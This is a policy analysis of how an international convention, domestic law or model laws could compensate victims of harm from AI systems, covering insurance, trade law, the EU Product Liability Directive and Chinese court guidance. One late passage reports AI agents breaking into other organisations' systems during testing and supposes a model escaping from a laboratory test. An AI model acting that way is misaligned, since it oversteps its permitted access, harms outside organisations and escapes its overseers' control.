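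Conditions on market access are much weaker once people can download a model than when they have to use it through the developer. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows both situations. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot began selling access through its API in October 2026, at $2 per million input tokens (small units of text) and $10 per million output tokens. A company that wants foreign customers to pay those prices has a reason to meet their countries' conditions.

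In early November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). If a country banned Moonshot's paid service, downloaded copies would keep working. An injunction under a law like the AI LEAD Act might force an American website to remove the files, but it would not remove them from computers that already held them.

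This model is too important for a convention to ignore. Willison reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it at 55 at launch, ahead of several leading closed models and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58. Export controls on chips might not stop people from running it, because Huawei has announced support for the model on its own systems, according to TechNode.

Member states would keep some leverage because of the model's size. Its 2.8 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take up 2.8 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer's memory can hold. Most users will therefore rent the model from a hosting company, and member states could require hosts on their territory to insure any uncertified model they offer. A host would know little about the model it was insuring, so it might charge a lot or refuse to offer it. Smaller models that run on private machines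 would escape this rule.

Member states could also act before a developer releases a model's weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as open-weight, and the company released the weights less than two weeks after the paid service. Under a convention, member states could refuse to certify a paid service unless the developer's insurance also covered copies of the published model for a set period, for example five years. This would affect only developers that wanted to keep selling in member states.

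A sales condition in State D does not cover a model that nobody sells there. Suppose criminals in a non-party state rent a model from a company that serves only its home market, and use it to cause a blackout in State D. The company never needed a certificate, so it has no insurance for the victims to claim. The oil convention has a similar gap, because a tanker that passes a Party's coast without entering its ports can avoid the insurance check. If the company sold to even one Party, its insurance would have to cover harm in every Party, including State D. Otherwise, victims would need a compensation fund that paid when the responsible company could not be made to pay.

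### Trade law, retaliation and lost access

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules let governments restrict trade to protect life or health, or for essential security, but not use safety as cover for protectionism. According to Trager and colleagues, a WTO panel deciding whether a restriction was necessary would consider how important its aim was, how far it served that aim, how much it limited trade, and whether a milder measure was reasonably available. They think restrictions based on agreed international standards would probably pass this test if they reduced the risk, but note that lawyers dispute how far trade law covers AI.

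The last part of that test is a bigger problem for their own scheme than for compulsory insurance. A developer shut out because of its home country could argue that checking its insurance would protect victims while disrupting trade less.

Treating foreign companies differently is also risky. In a case brought by Antigua, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted in 2005 that the United States could restrict online gambling to protect public morals, but faulted the restrictions because American law appeared to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races. An AI convention should therefore require the same insurance from domestic and foreign developers. Requiring foreign developers to appoint local agents is easier to defend, since courts can already reach domestic companies. However, Digital Policy Alert's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development Act*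 classes the AI LEAD Act's version of this rule as a "local operations requirement", which trading partners might challenge as a trade barrier.

A government that dislikes the conditions may retaliate without going to the WTO. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. A large group of countries would be harder to pressure than Canada was alone. The United States might also have less ground to complain if it adopted similar controls. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the MONITOR Act, a new Senate bill that would require government approval before a company released an advanced model.

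Small countries have more reason to worry about losing access to AI models. In 2024 Meta withheld a model from the European Union, citing unpredictable regulation, and a developer would give up a much smaller market more readily. Shared certificates reduce this risk, because a developer that already qualifies for Europe can sell in a small member state at little extra cost. The organisation that Trager and colleagues propose could also monitor companies on behalf of countries that can't afford to do so themselves.

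### How large a group of markets?

A developer will accept the conditions if it earns more from the member states than the conditions cost. Suppose $5 billion of insurance costs $100 million a year. Most of that pays for capital that the insurer must keep ready, however few countries the policy covers. The table compares two hypothetical developers, one earning $5 billion a year after the cost of serving its customers and the other $500 million. It assumes that each group of states contributes to those earnings in proportion to its approximate share of world economic output.

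| Members | Share of world output | Larger developer earns there | Smaller developer earns there |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small country | 0.2 per cent | $10 million | $1 million |
| European Union | 18 per cent | $900 million | $90 million |
| EU, UK, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia | 30 per cent | $1.5 billion | $150 million |
| The same group and the United States | 56 per cent | $2.8 billion | $280 million |

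On these figures, the EU alone could bring in the larger developer but not quite the smaller one, while the group of 30 per cent could bring in both. As a precedent for the EU's influence, Trager and colleagues cite Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft, which adopted its privacy rules to keep access to its market. But economic output probably overstates the group's weight, because so much spending on AI takes place in the United States and China.

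A group with about 30 per cent of world output therefore looks like a sensible minimum for hosted services.

The first few countries to join should not have to impose the market-access conditions alone. The 1992 oil convention could not take effect until ten states had joined, including four with large tanker fleets. An AI convention could similarly delay the conditions until its members accounted for, say, 25 per cent of world output.

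## Which states would gain from a convention, and which would lose?

A convention will cover a large group of markets only if enough governments expect to benefit from it. It would move money from the few countries that build frontier AI to the many that use it, so the two sides would want different terms.

### Who builds AI and who uses it

In 2025 American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. The United States held about 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China 15 per cent. A session co-chair gave these figures at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, according to the UN's *Thematic discussion 3*.

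Users are much more spread out. A billion people use the leading American AI platforms, and more than three quarters of them are outside the United States, according to the White House's science and technology director, Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*.

In *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, Tony Oweke calls AI a technology "developed by a few but deployed to many". Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. One of Oweke's examples is cancer-detection software trained on data from rich countries, which misdiagnoses patients elsewhere. A convention limited to catastrophes would not cover such errors unless it counted many small injuries together, so countries that import AI may want a lower threshold of harm than countries that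 export it.

The table sets out what each group would gain and give up.

| Group | Would gain | Would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Producer states, where frontier developers are based | A cap on what their companies owe, and one set of rules abroad | Money for claims that now fail, and control over evidence and enforcement |
| Host states, which have data centres but few developers | Clear rules on whether they or their cloud companies can be liable | Freedom to refuse requests for logs |
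| Exposed states, which mainly use foreign systems | An insured company that victims can sue at home | Claims above the cap or against other companies, and freedom to write stricter laws |

Foreign models can harm producer states too. American companies can download Chinese open-weight models, and an attacker could use one against an American power grid. The United States would then want the kind of treaty that State D wants after the blackout.

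### What governments have said

None of the statements below commits a government to a treaty on compensation for AI harm.

**United States.** "We totally reject global governance of AI," Kratsios said in a February 2026 speech that did not mention liability. MeriTalk's Klein reports that the United States is promoting performance-based rules abroad instead of centralised global regulation. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that an American official in Geneva stressed adoption and economic growth. The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules at home, but that preference does not commit it to helping foreign victims collect damages.

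**China.** China is building its own international institutions. It proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries agreed to set up in July 2026, and plans to host it in Shanghai. In a speech on helping countries build AI capacity, China's UN ambassador called for global governance of AI to "keep pace with the times" (Fu (2026), in *Remarks by China’s Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*). It is unclear from that call whether China would let its companies pay foreign claims.

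The United States and China both joined the space liability convention. China also joined the 1992 oil convention but applies the accompanying fund convention only to Hong Kong, while the United States joined neither and relies on its own oil-spill law. The United States joined a nuclear treaty, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, which channels claims to the plant's operator and so protects American companies that supply reactors abroad. An exporting country can therefore want a liability treaty that shields its exporters.

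**European Union.** In October 2026 European Commissioner Jozef Síkela told the European Parliament that the EU wanted to cooperate on testing models, verification and security. Soares (2026) reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* that one member in the same debate proposed an international inspection regime with liability requirements, and another proposed a binding treaty that included the United States and China. Both were personal proposals. A treaty would also need the support of national governments, whose reluctance the Commission blamed for the failure of its AI Liability Directive.

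**United Kingdom.** Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
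- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The list does not include liability or compensation, though incident reports and outside checks would give victims useful evidence. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) warns that Britain needs the United States and China on board. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report on a Politico story, says this will be difficult because Britain must reconcile American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies.

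**India.** Oweke explains that India's 2025 AI guidelines are non-binding and build on existing laws. They suggest grading a company's liability by its role, the level of risk and how careful it was, which is closer to negligence than to strict liability. They apply within India and include nothing on whether it would join an international scheme.

**Brazil.** According to the United Nations' *Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights*, an automatic transcript, a Brazilian official told the Geneva meeting that private companies should have more liability for content that others post, and should remedy harm they contribute to through paid content. This is the clearest support for liability from any of these governments, but it concerns online platforms, not accidents such as the blackout. Brazil's general AI bill was still waiting for the lower house of its Congress when Oweke wrote.

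**Developing countries.** The Group of 77 (2026), a bloc of developing countries, told the Geneva meeting on behalf of itself and China that accountability is essential, but its statement did not mention liability or compensation. It asked for training, finance, technology and room to set national policy. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, explains in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that these countries fear becoming dependent on foreign AI. A paper it published, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Good Governance* (2026), supports making vendors liable for AI decisions in public administration.

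Other participants in Geneva showed more interest in liability than most governments did. In a poll at the human-rights session, the audience said responsibility for AI agents should fall first on the company that developed the model, then on the public authority that allowed the system, then on the organisation that deployed it. Morocco's minister called for records of which agent did what, a named person in charge and quick redress. The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* reports that participants at a separate event in Geneva pressed for workable liability and remedy mechanisms, and for training judges to use them.

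That interest did not become an agreed aim. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* summarises four areas of convergence that the co-chairs saw, and liability is not among them. One reason may be that governments had other priorities. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations before the meeting, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. Supporters of a convention can try again in New York in May 2027, but the UN has not yet authorised any later meeting.

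### What would companies want?

A global company may prefer one capped regime to many uncapped ones. Suppose a flaw causes $3 billion of damage in each of 20 countries. If every country held the developer fully liable, it could owe $60 billion. Under a convention that capped liability at $10 billion for the whole incident, it would owe a sixth of that. Vaccine makers also worried about uncapped liability in many countries during the pandemic.

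Companies already complain about differing safety rules. A speaker from Infosys, an Indian technology company, said at a meeting in Geneva that "transparency" means explaining a model in one international standard, but means keeping evidence and logs in the EU's AI Act. Infosys tried to use AI to match the rules to one another and found it harder than expected. In AfICTA's *Joint Business Statement at UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), business groups also asked the meeting for interoperable rules. These complaints are about compliance, so they are only indirect evidence that companies would accept common rules on liability.

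Companies would also disagree with one another. A deployer would welcome a treaty that channelled claims to developers. If the treaty required insurance, a small developer might be unable to afford it, while a large one could use the requirement to keep competitors out. A developer that expects foreign victims to lose in court has little reason to want a treaty. OpenAI and Anthropic took opposite sides on the Illinois immunity bill, so even the leading developers may not negotiate as a bloc.

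### How rivalry between the United States and China gets in the way

Suppose insurance and fund contributions cost each frontier developer $500 million a year. If the United States joined and China did not, American companies would have to pay wherever they did business, while Chinese companies would pay only if they sold in member states. China would face the same problem if it joined alone. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts the American lead at about seven months, so either government could worry that a modest cost would help its rival.

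Sharing evidence would be harder still. A court investigating the blackout might need the developer's logs, test results and details of the model's safeguards. Those records could also show a rival what the model can do and how to bypass those safeguards. Each government might suspect that a claim was a way to collect intelligence, especially if the other government was paying the claimant's lawyers.

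Paying compensation could also look like an admission. If a Chinese model caused a blackout in an American ally, China might refuse to pay for fear that others would treat the payment as proof of an attack. A convention could let a company or state pay without admitting fault, as the Soviet Union did over Cosmos 954. The independent experts who examine sensitive records could come from neutral countries.

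Formal AI talks between the United States and China brought modest results, the most significant of which was a joint statement in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). That statement required neither government to pay anyone or disclose anything, so it is weak evidence that the two could agree on compensation.

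### A cap in exchange for strict liability

The most obvious bargain would make developers strictly liable to victims but cap that liability. Whether both sides would accept it depends on what would happen without a treaty.

Suppose the developer can pay $15 billion. The convention would cap its liability at $10 billion but give victims a 90 per cent chance of collecting that sum. The developer's expected payment after a blackout would then be $9 billion.

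| Victims' chance of collecting $15 billion without a treaty | Expected payment without a treaty | Expected payment with the convention | Who gains from the convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | $1.5 billion | $9 billion | Victims |
| 60 per cent | $9 billion | $9 billion | Neither, on average |
| 80 per cent | $12 billion | $9 billion | The developer |

Producer states have little reason to accept this bargain as long as foreign victims rarely win. The bargain becomes more attractive as national courts and legislatures get tougher on developers, so a victory for the Tumbler Ridge families could make American companies more interested in a treaty. Both sides might also gain near the middle of the table, because a convention would reduce legal costs and remove the developer's risk of losing everything.

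Exposed states should be careful about the size of the cap, because inflation would erode a fixed one. At 3 per cent inflation, a $10 billion cap would lose almost half its real value in 20 years. A treaty could raise the cap automatically each year, so that members would not have to negotiate and ratify an amendment.

India made a similar trade when it gave up its broad right to recover money from nuclear suppliers. Exposed states might likewise accept a low liability cap if they feared losing access to AI, but negotiating together would strengthen their position.

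### Who would pay into a fund?

Suppose members wanted a fund to collect $1 billion a year. The table divides that sum among countries in two ways, by their share of notable models and by their share of computing power.

| Measure | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models in 2025 | $551 million | $327 million | $121 million |
| Computing power in the largest clusters | $750 million | $150 million | $100 million |

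Using computing power instead of models would add about $200 million a year to the United States' bill and cut China's by more than half.

A charge on revenue earned in member states might be easier to agree on. It would not depend on where a developer was based, and it could start before either the United States or China joined. But Chinese developers that give their models away would pay little, though drafters could address this by also charging the companies that host open-weight models. The United States might also treat the charge as another digital services tax.

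The fund could also help win over exposed states by paying for some of the capacity-building they want, such as training judges and equipping laboratories to investigate AI accidents. State D would then benefit from membership even if it never had a blackout.

### Starting with willing states

The remaining countries could begin without the United States and China. But the remaining countries produced only 13 of the 107 notable AI models in 2025, so the treaty would depend heavily on the conditions they set for foreign developers to enter their markets.

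A small group could agree on courts, evidence and insurance more quickly than the whole G20, and later members could see how the rules worked before joining. But the group might write terms that producer states would never accept. The Council of Europe's negotiators faced this problem and weakened their AI convention to keep the United States involved.

The founding members could instead leave developers' liability uncapped by default and cap it only for developers whose home states join and agree to enforce judgments. This would give producer states a reason to join. Developers from other countries might complain of discrimination under trade law, so the treaty would have to tie the cap closely to the home state's duty to enforce judgments, a duty that makes victims more likely to be paid.

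### Joining and leaving

Rival states may each refuse to join first. A treaty could let the United States and China ratify separately but delay their main duties until both had done so. Neither would then bear the costs alone, but either could block those duties by refusing to ratify. A deadline would weaken that veto if the first state to ratify could then choose to proceed without the other.

The fund should not cover losses a state suffered before joining, such as State D's losses from the blackout if it joined the month after. Otherwise every exposed state could avoid contributing until it needed the money.

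Governments will also want to know how they can leave a convention. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally cannot withdraw from a treaty that has no withdrawal clause unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A state can also cite a fundamental change of circumstances, but the test is strict. Finke thinks one such change might be that a country outside an AI treaty catches up with the treaty's members.

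Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal from a treaty that limits AI development, because a company has built a frontier data centre in about that time. A liability convention needs a longer notice period. The 1992 oil convention requires at least a year, which gives companies and victims time to arrange other insurance.

Notice of withdrawal alone would not protect victims of models already in use. Suppose the developer released its model in 2028, State A left the convention in January 2031 and the blackout happened that March. If the treaty covered only accidents that occurred during State A's membership, the families would have no claim under it. For any model released while State A was a member, the treaty could instead require State A to keep enforcing judgments, and the developer to keep its insurance, for five years after withdrawal.

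## Could domestic law or a model law do the job without a treaty?

Governments that cannot agree on a convention can still change their own laws. A country with a large market can give its residents someone local to sue when a foreign AI system harms them. Countries can also copy a common text, called a model law, into their national laws without signing a treaty.

### How the EU reaches foreign companies

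The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, is a detailed example of the first approach, and a treaty could also adapt its disclosure rules. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). Products that reach the market by then stay under a 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product.

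The directive now treats software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. It does not cover information, such as a dangerous recipe in an e-book, so courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's wrong medical advice is more like that recipe or faulty software.

Manufacturers are liable without fault, but only for defects. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The victim must prove the defect and that it caused the damage, though the directive's presumptions can help.

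For products from outside the EU, the directive gives victims several possible defendants:

1. The manufacturer is liable, and so is the maker of a defective component.
2. The importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU are liable alongside them.
3. If there is no importer or representative in the EU, a company that stores, packs or dispatches the product can be liable.
4. If the victim cannot identify any of these companies in the EU, a distributor is liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month.

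Victims can claim the full amount from any company liable for the damage, but the directive does not require these companies to carry insurance.

### The blackout in an EU country

Suppose State D belongs to the EU, States A and C do not, and the deployer first sold its grid software in 2027. The software is a product, and the developer's model is a component of it. If a flaw in the model made the software defective, the families could sue both the developer and the deployer. They would also want a defendant with property in the EU, so they could collect without going to State A.

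They might not find one with enough money. An EU reseller that supplied the software to the electricity company may count as the importer. If the company instead bought the software online from State C, there may be no importer, because a company that only uses a product does not place it on the market. Nobody stores or packs a download, so the third kind of defendant is unlikely to exist either.

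The EU's AI Act requires most foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint an authorised representative, but the representative could be a small office with few assets.

The table shows which losses the families, households and businesses of State D could claim under the directive.

| Victim | Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Bereaved family | Funeral costs and lost financial support | Yes |
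| Bereaved family | Grief | Only if national law compensates it |
| Survivor with a medically recognised psychological illness | Treatment and lost income | Yes |
| Household | Ruined appliances and spoiled food | Yes |
| Self-employed designer | A laptop used for both work and leisure | Yes |
| The same designer | Work files lost from the laptop | No |
| Worker sent home without pay, but not injured | A week's wages | No |
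| Factory owner | Ruined machines | No |
| Factory owner | Lost trade during the blackout | No |

Suppose courts award $2 million for each of the 300 deaths and households lost $500 million of property. The directive would cover $1.1 billion of a total loss of $40.6 billion, or about 2.7 per cent.

The developer has $15 billion, so it could pay those claims in full if the families could reach its assets. The directive forbids member states to cap the developer's liability. The families might therefore do better than under a convention that spread the same $15 billion over every kind of loss and paid about 37 cents on the dollar. But businesses would have to rely on other national laws, which might require them to prove fault. If they won, they would compete with the families for the developer's money.

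Unlimited liability is less useful in a disaster that kills 100,000 people, because the developer would run out of money. The directive lets member states use compensation schemes when the liable companies are insolvent, preferably ones not funded with public money, but does not require them to set any up.

### Ways out for the developer

The developer is not liable if it can prove that even the most advanced scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. This could be a wide exemption for frontier models, whose behaviour sometimes surprises their developers. However, courts will have to reconcile it with the directive's introductory notes, which suggest that a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour.

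State D could avoid that argument by abolishing the defence for AI grid software. Member states may do this for specific kinds of product if the public interest justifies it, but they must first notify the European Commission and allow time for its opinion.

A component maker is also not liable if the defect came from the design of the finished product. If the deployer had left out a manual override and the model worked properly, the families could sue only the deployer, which may have little money.

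The directive is stricter about sabotage than the 1992 oil convention. If a hacker caused the blackout by exploiting a security flaw that made the software defective, the manufacturer would remain fully liable. But if a terrorist used a chatbot to plan the attack, the families would first have to show that the chatbot was defective.

Claims normally expire ten years after the product reaches the market, whereas under the Vienna Convention on nuclear damage the ten years run from the accident. If the deployer sold the software in 2027 and never substantially modified it, the families would have no claim over a blackout in 2038.

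**Open-source software.** The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that its maker supplies outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product and sells it is liable for any defects, but the original maker is not. If a university had published the model in the blackout case, the families could not sue the university under the directive.

The position of companies that publish models is less clear. Moonshot AI sells access to the same model it gives away, so a court might treat the free release as part of its business. The directive also describes open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared, so a developer that publishes only a model's weights may not meet that description.

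### The AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to fill some of these gaps. It would have made claims based on fault easier to prove. Businesses as well as individuals could have used it for any loss that their national law already recognised, so the owner of the idle factory might have had a claim.

Some experts wanted the proposal to go further. The Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence's *Liability for Harms Across the AI Lifecycle* (2024) describes a study by the European Parliament's research service that recommended strict liability for AI systems banned under the AI Act and for some harm from high-risk systems. It also recommended that the directive cover general-purpose models. For supply chains, the study suggested examining a presumption that companies share liability equally, and a rule that places more liability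 on powerful upstream developers.

The Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament called for it to be revived. Soares reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed national governments for the withdrawal and argued that other EU laws already covered some aspects of liability.

Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, argued that the maker of an exploding phone charger has to pay damages and asked why AI companies should not. The comparison will soon be weaker, because the Product Liability Directive puts software and chargers under the same rules. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, made the stronger objection that fines under that law punish companies without compensating anyone. Businesses that sue, in particular, would still have to prove fault and causation without the help the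 AI Liability Directive would have given them.

Recent incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during testing have added to the pressure. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says that several members of the Parliament see gaps in the law that leave people and businesses without full protection. The Product Liability Directive applies only to products that have been placed on the EU market or put into service there, so it would probably not cover a model that escaped from a test in an American laboratory. Hugging Face could not have used the directive anyway, because only individuals can claim under it for their own losses.

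### China's guidance to its courts

China has no comprehensive AI law, but its Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles on AI disputes on 7 September 2026. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the articles guide judges in applying existing law and do not create new law, though they carry considerable authority in practice.

Article 3, in 最高人民法院's *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), the court's own Chinese text, makes fault the general rule. A company is liable only if it was at fault, unless an existing law imposes strict liability or presumes fault. Judges should consider:

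- where people used the system, and how autonomous and transparent it was;
- how serious and widespread its risks were;
- what the developer or provider did to prevent harm, and what was technically possible;
- how far the user could foresee and control the harm.

The court also wants judges to distinguish open models from closed ones, and general-purpose models from specialised ones, because their makers have different degrees of control. Zhao says the court chose the fault rule because heavy liability could discourage innovation in a young industry. But some members of the court's judicial committee wanted to restrain developers' pursuit of profit and make them take more responsibility for safety, according to *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), an account of the drafting in the court system's newspaper, 人民法院报.

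Defective products are an exception to the fault rule. The articles confirm that road accident victims can claim from the carmaker if a defect in the car caused the accident, as 刘 (2026) reports in *“临危甩锅”成历史！最高法首份涉人工智能司法裁判规则出台*, a Chinese news story. If a defect in a car with driver assistance and the driver's mistake together caused the accident, victims can sue both the driver and the manufacturer. Courts can also order the companies that hold the car's data to hand over complete records of what the system did.

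The families would not have to prove fault if a Chinese court treated the grid software as a defective product, but they probably would if it treated the model as a service. For harmful content such as defamation, a provider of generative AI is liable if it fails to act promptly after the victim notifies it. That rule would not help after a blackout, because the notice would come too late.

Under the articles, courts may also excuse someone who provides open-source code modules for free and publicly explains the modules' functions and safety risks, according to 人民法院报's summary, *以人为本智能向善* (2026). This rule is among the articles on intellectual property, so it may not apply to deaths or property damage.

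Families in State D could benefit from the articles if they sued a Chinese developer in China. But in a product liability case there, State D's law would normally apply unless the families chose Chinese law, so the court's guidance on fault might not matter.

### Laws based on harmful effects

A government could also apply its law to a foreign company that sells nothing on its territory. In 2024 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group, gathered experts to discuss a frontier AI bill the British government was preparing. The group's summary, *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024), suggests covering companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the United Kingdom.

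Caputo and colleagues present this clause as a backstop. Britain would normally rely on foreign regulators if their assurances were credible, but keep the power to act directly in an emergency. They also propose free safety evaluations to encourage developers of open-weight models to take part. Britain still has no such law two years later.

The proposal concerns regulation, but State D could put a similar clause in a liability law. That clause would cover an attack by criminals who rented a model its developer had never sold in State D. Neither the EU directive nor a market-access condition would cover such an attack. The word "foreseeable" might exclude a failure nobody expected. The families would also have the usual trouble collecting damages if the developer had no property in State D.

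Caputo and colleagues also mention a possible "London Effect", in which British rules influence how companies behave elsewhere. This is plausible for safety testing, because a developer that fixes a dangerous flaw to satisfy British regulators will probably not sell the flawed version in State D. The effect is less plausible for compensation, because a duty to pay British victims gives the developer no reason to pay anyone else.

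### Shared principles

A second alternative to a treaty is for countries to adopt similar laws voluntarily. The Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence, a group within the UN's Internet Governance Forum, supports this approach in its October 2024 draft paper. The group argues that common principles would stop companies from moving to countries with lenient rules and help poorer countries benefit from others' expertise.

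The group discusses several ideas without endorsing a particular law. One idea is a "chain of responsibility" that would place heavier duties on companies that build the underlying models, giving them a reason to check the businesses they supply. Others are specialised courts for AI cases and, as a more immediate step, training for ordinary judges.

Its survey of national laws found that the EU had paid the most attention to AI liability and that most countries were at an early stage. The African Union's AI strategy called for accountability but contained no liability framework, and a white paper from Japan's ruling party did not mention liability. A South Korean bill from 2023 would have made operators of high-risk AI liable if they broke its safety duties. It would also have promoted insurance and created a committee to mediate claims, but it would have excused defects nobody could have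 anticipated.

Countries with no rules of their own may find it easier to adopt a common text, since they have less to change. But general principles would still allow very different laws. One country could make the developer strictly liable for a blackout while another required proof of fault, and both could say they had followed a principle of accountability.

The overlap between EU and Chinese rules suggests a more specific starting point. Both sets of rules make manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, let courts demand evidence from companies, and protect some people who share software for free. Negotiators would find it harder to agree on rules for AI services that are not clearly products.

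### Model laws

A model law is more precise than a set of principles because it contains articles that a legislature can enact. In 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted a model law on automated contracting, which covers contracts that automated systems, including AI, make or carry out. That law would not help the families in State D, who had no contract with the developer or the deployer.

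The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, began a project on principles of civil liability for AI in 2024. Its texts are not binding but can be very influential. Most American states accepted strict liability for defective products after the institute endorsed it in the 1960s. But the institute writes mainly for American courts, so a text for the whole world would more naturally come from UNCITRAL, the Hague Conference or UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental organisation that works to harmonise private law.

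A model law can help with cross-border enforcement. About 60 countries have based legislation on UNCITRAL's 1997 model law on insolvency, which helps courts recognise foreign bankruptcy proceedings. The United States enacted its version in 2005 without requiring other countries to do the same. State A could enact a model AI law requiring its courts to enforce compensation judgments from State D.

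State A would have less reason to adopt a law on AI compensation, though, than one on court cooperation in bankruptcies. Its own banks and businesses are often among the creditors in a bankruptcy, so they benefit when courts cooperate. A law on AI compensation would mainly send money from State A's companies abroad. In treaty negotiations, State A could ask for something in return, such as a cap on what those companies owe.

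International arbitration, in which companies settle disputes before private judges, shows how a model law and a treaty can work together. About 90 countries base their arbitration laws on an UNCITRAL model law. But the duty to enforce awards from other countries comes mainly from a 1958 treaty with more than 170 parties.

A model law also cannot create a single cap for a worldwide incident. If 20 countries each enacted a $10 billion cap and a flaw caused $3 billion of damage in each, no cap would apply and the developer would owe the full $60 billion. Victims might recover more this way than under a convention's single cap, if the developer could pay.

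### How the substitutes compare with a convention

| | Domestic law like the EU's | Principles or a model law | Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Foreign products sold in that market | Countries that choose to enact it, perhaps with changes | All Parties, and outside developers that sell there if the treaty sets market-access conditions |
| Certainty of payment | Good for small claims against a company with money, but weak for large losses unless the law requires insurance | Depends on what each country enacts, with no common fund | Highest if the treaty requires insurance and creates a fund, up to their limits |
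| Enforcement | Strong against property in the country or the EU, uncertain elsewhere | Strong only if the developer's home state enacts an enforcement rule and keeps it | Parties must enforce one another's judgments, but other states need not |
| Speed of adoption | About four years from the EU's proposal to its application | Fairly quick to draft, but slow and uneven to spread | Often slowest, since the Vienna Convention took 14 years to come into force |

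Domestic law can be even quicker when courts act without new legislation. According to 人民法院报, China's Supreme People's Court set up its drafting group in 2025 and published the articles the following year.

A jurisdiction with a large market could also obtain much of a convention's protection on its own. The EU could use ordinary legislation to impose the market-access conditions, including a requirement to carry $5 billion of insurance and a right to claim directly against the insurer.

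A small country that tried this alone would risk losing access to the models, so domestic law works best for people in large, rich markets. A family in State D, a small country outside the EU, would gain little from the EU's insurance rule unless the policy also covered harm in other countries.

Countries that legislate now can leave room for a later treaty. The EU's directive already excludes nuclear accidents that international conventions cover, and the EU could add a similar exception for AI incidents. The EU would probably need that exception to join a convention that capped developers' liability, because the directive does not allow caps.
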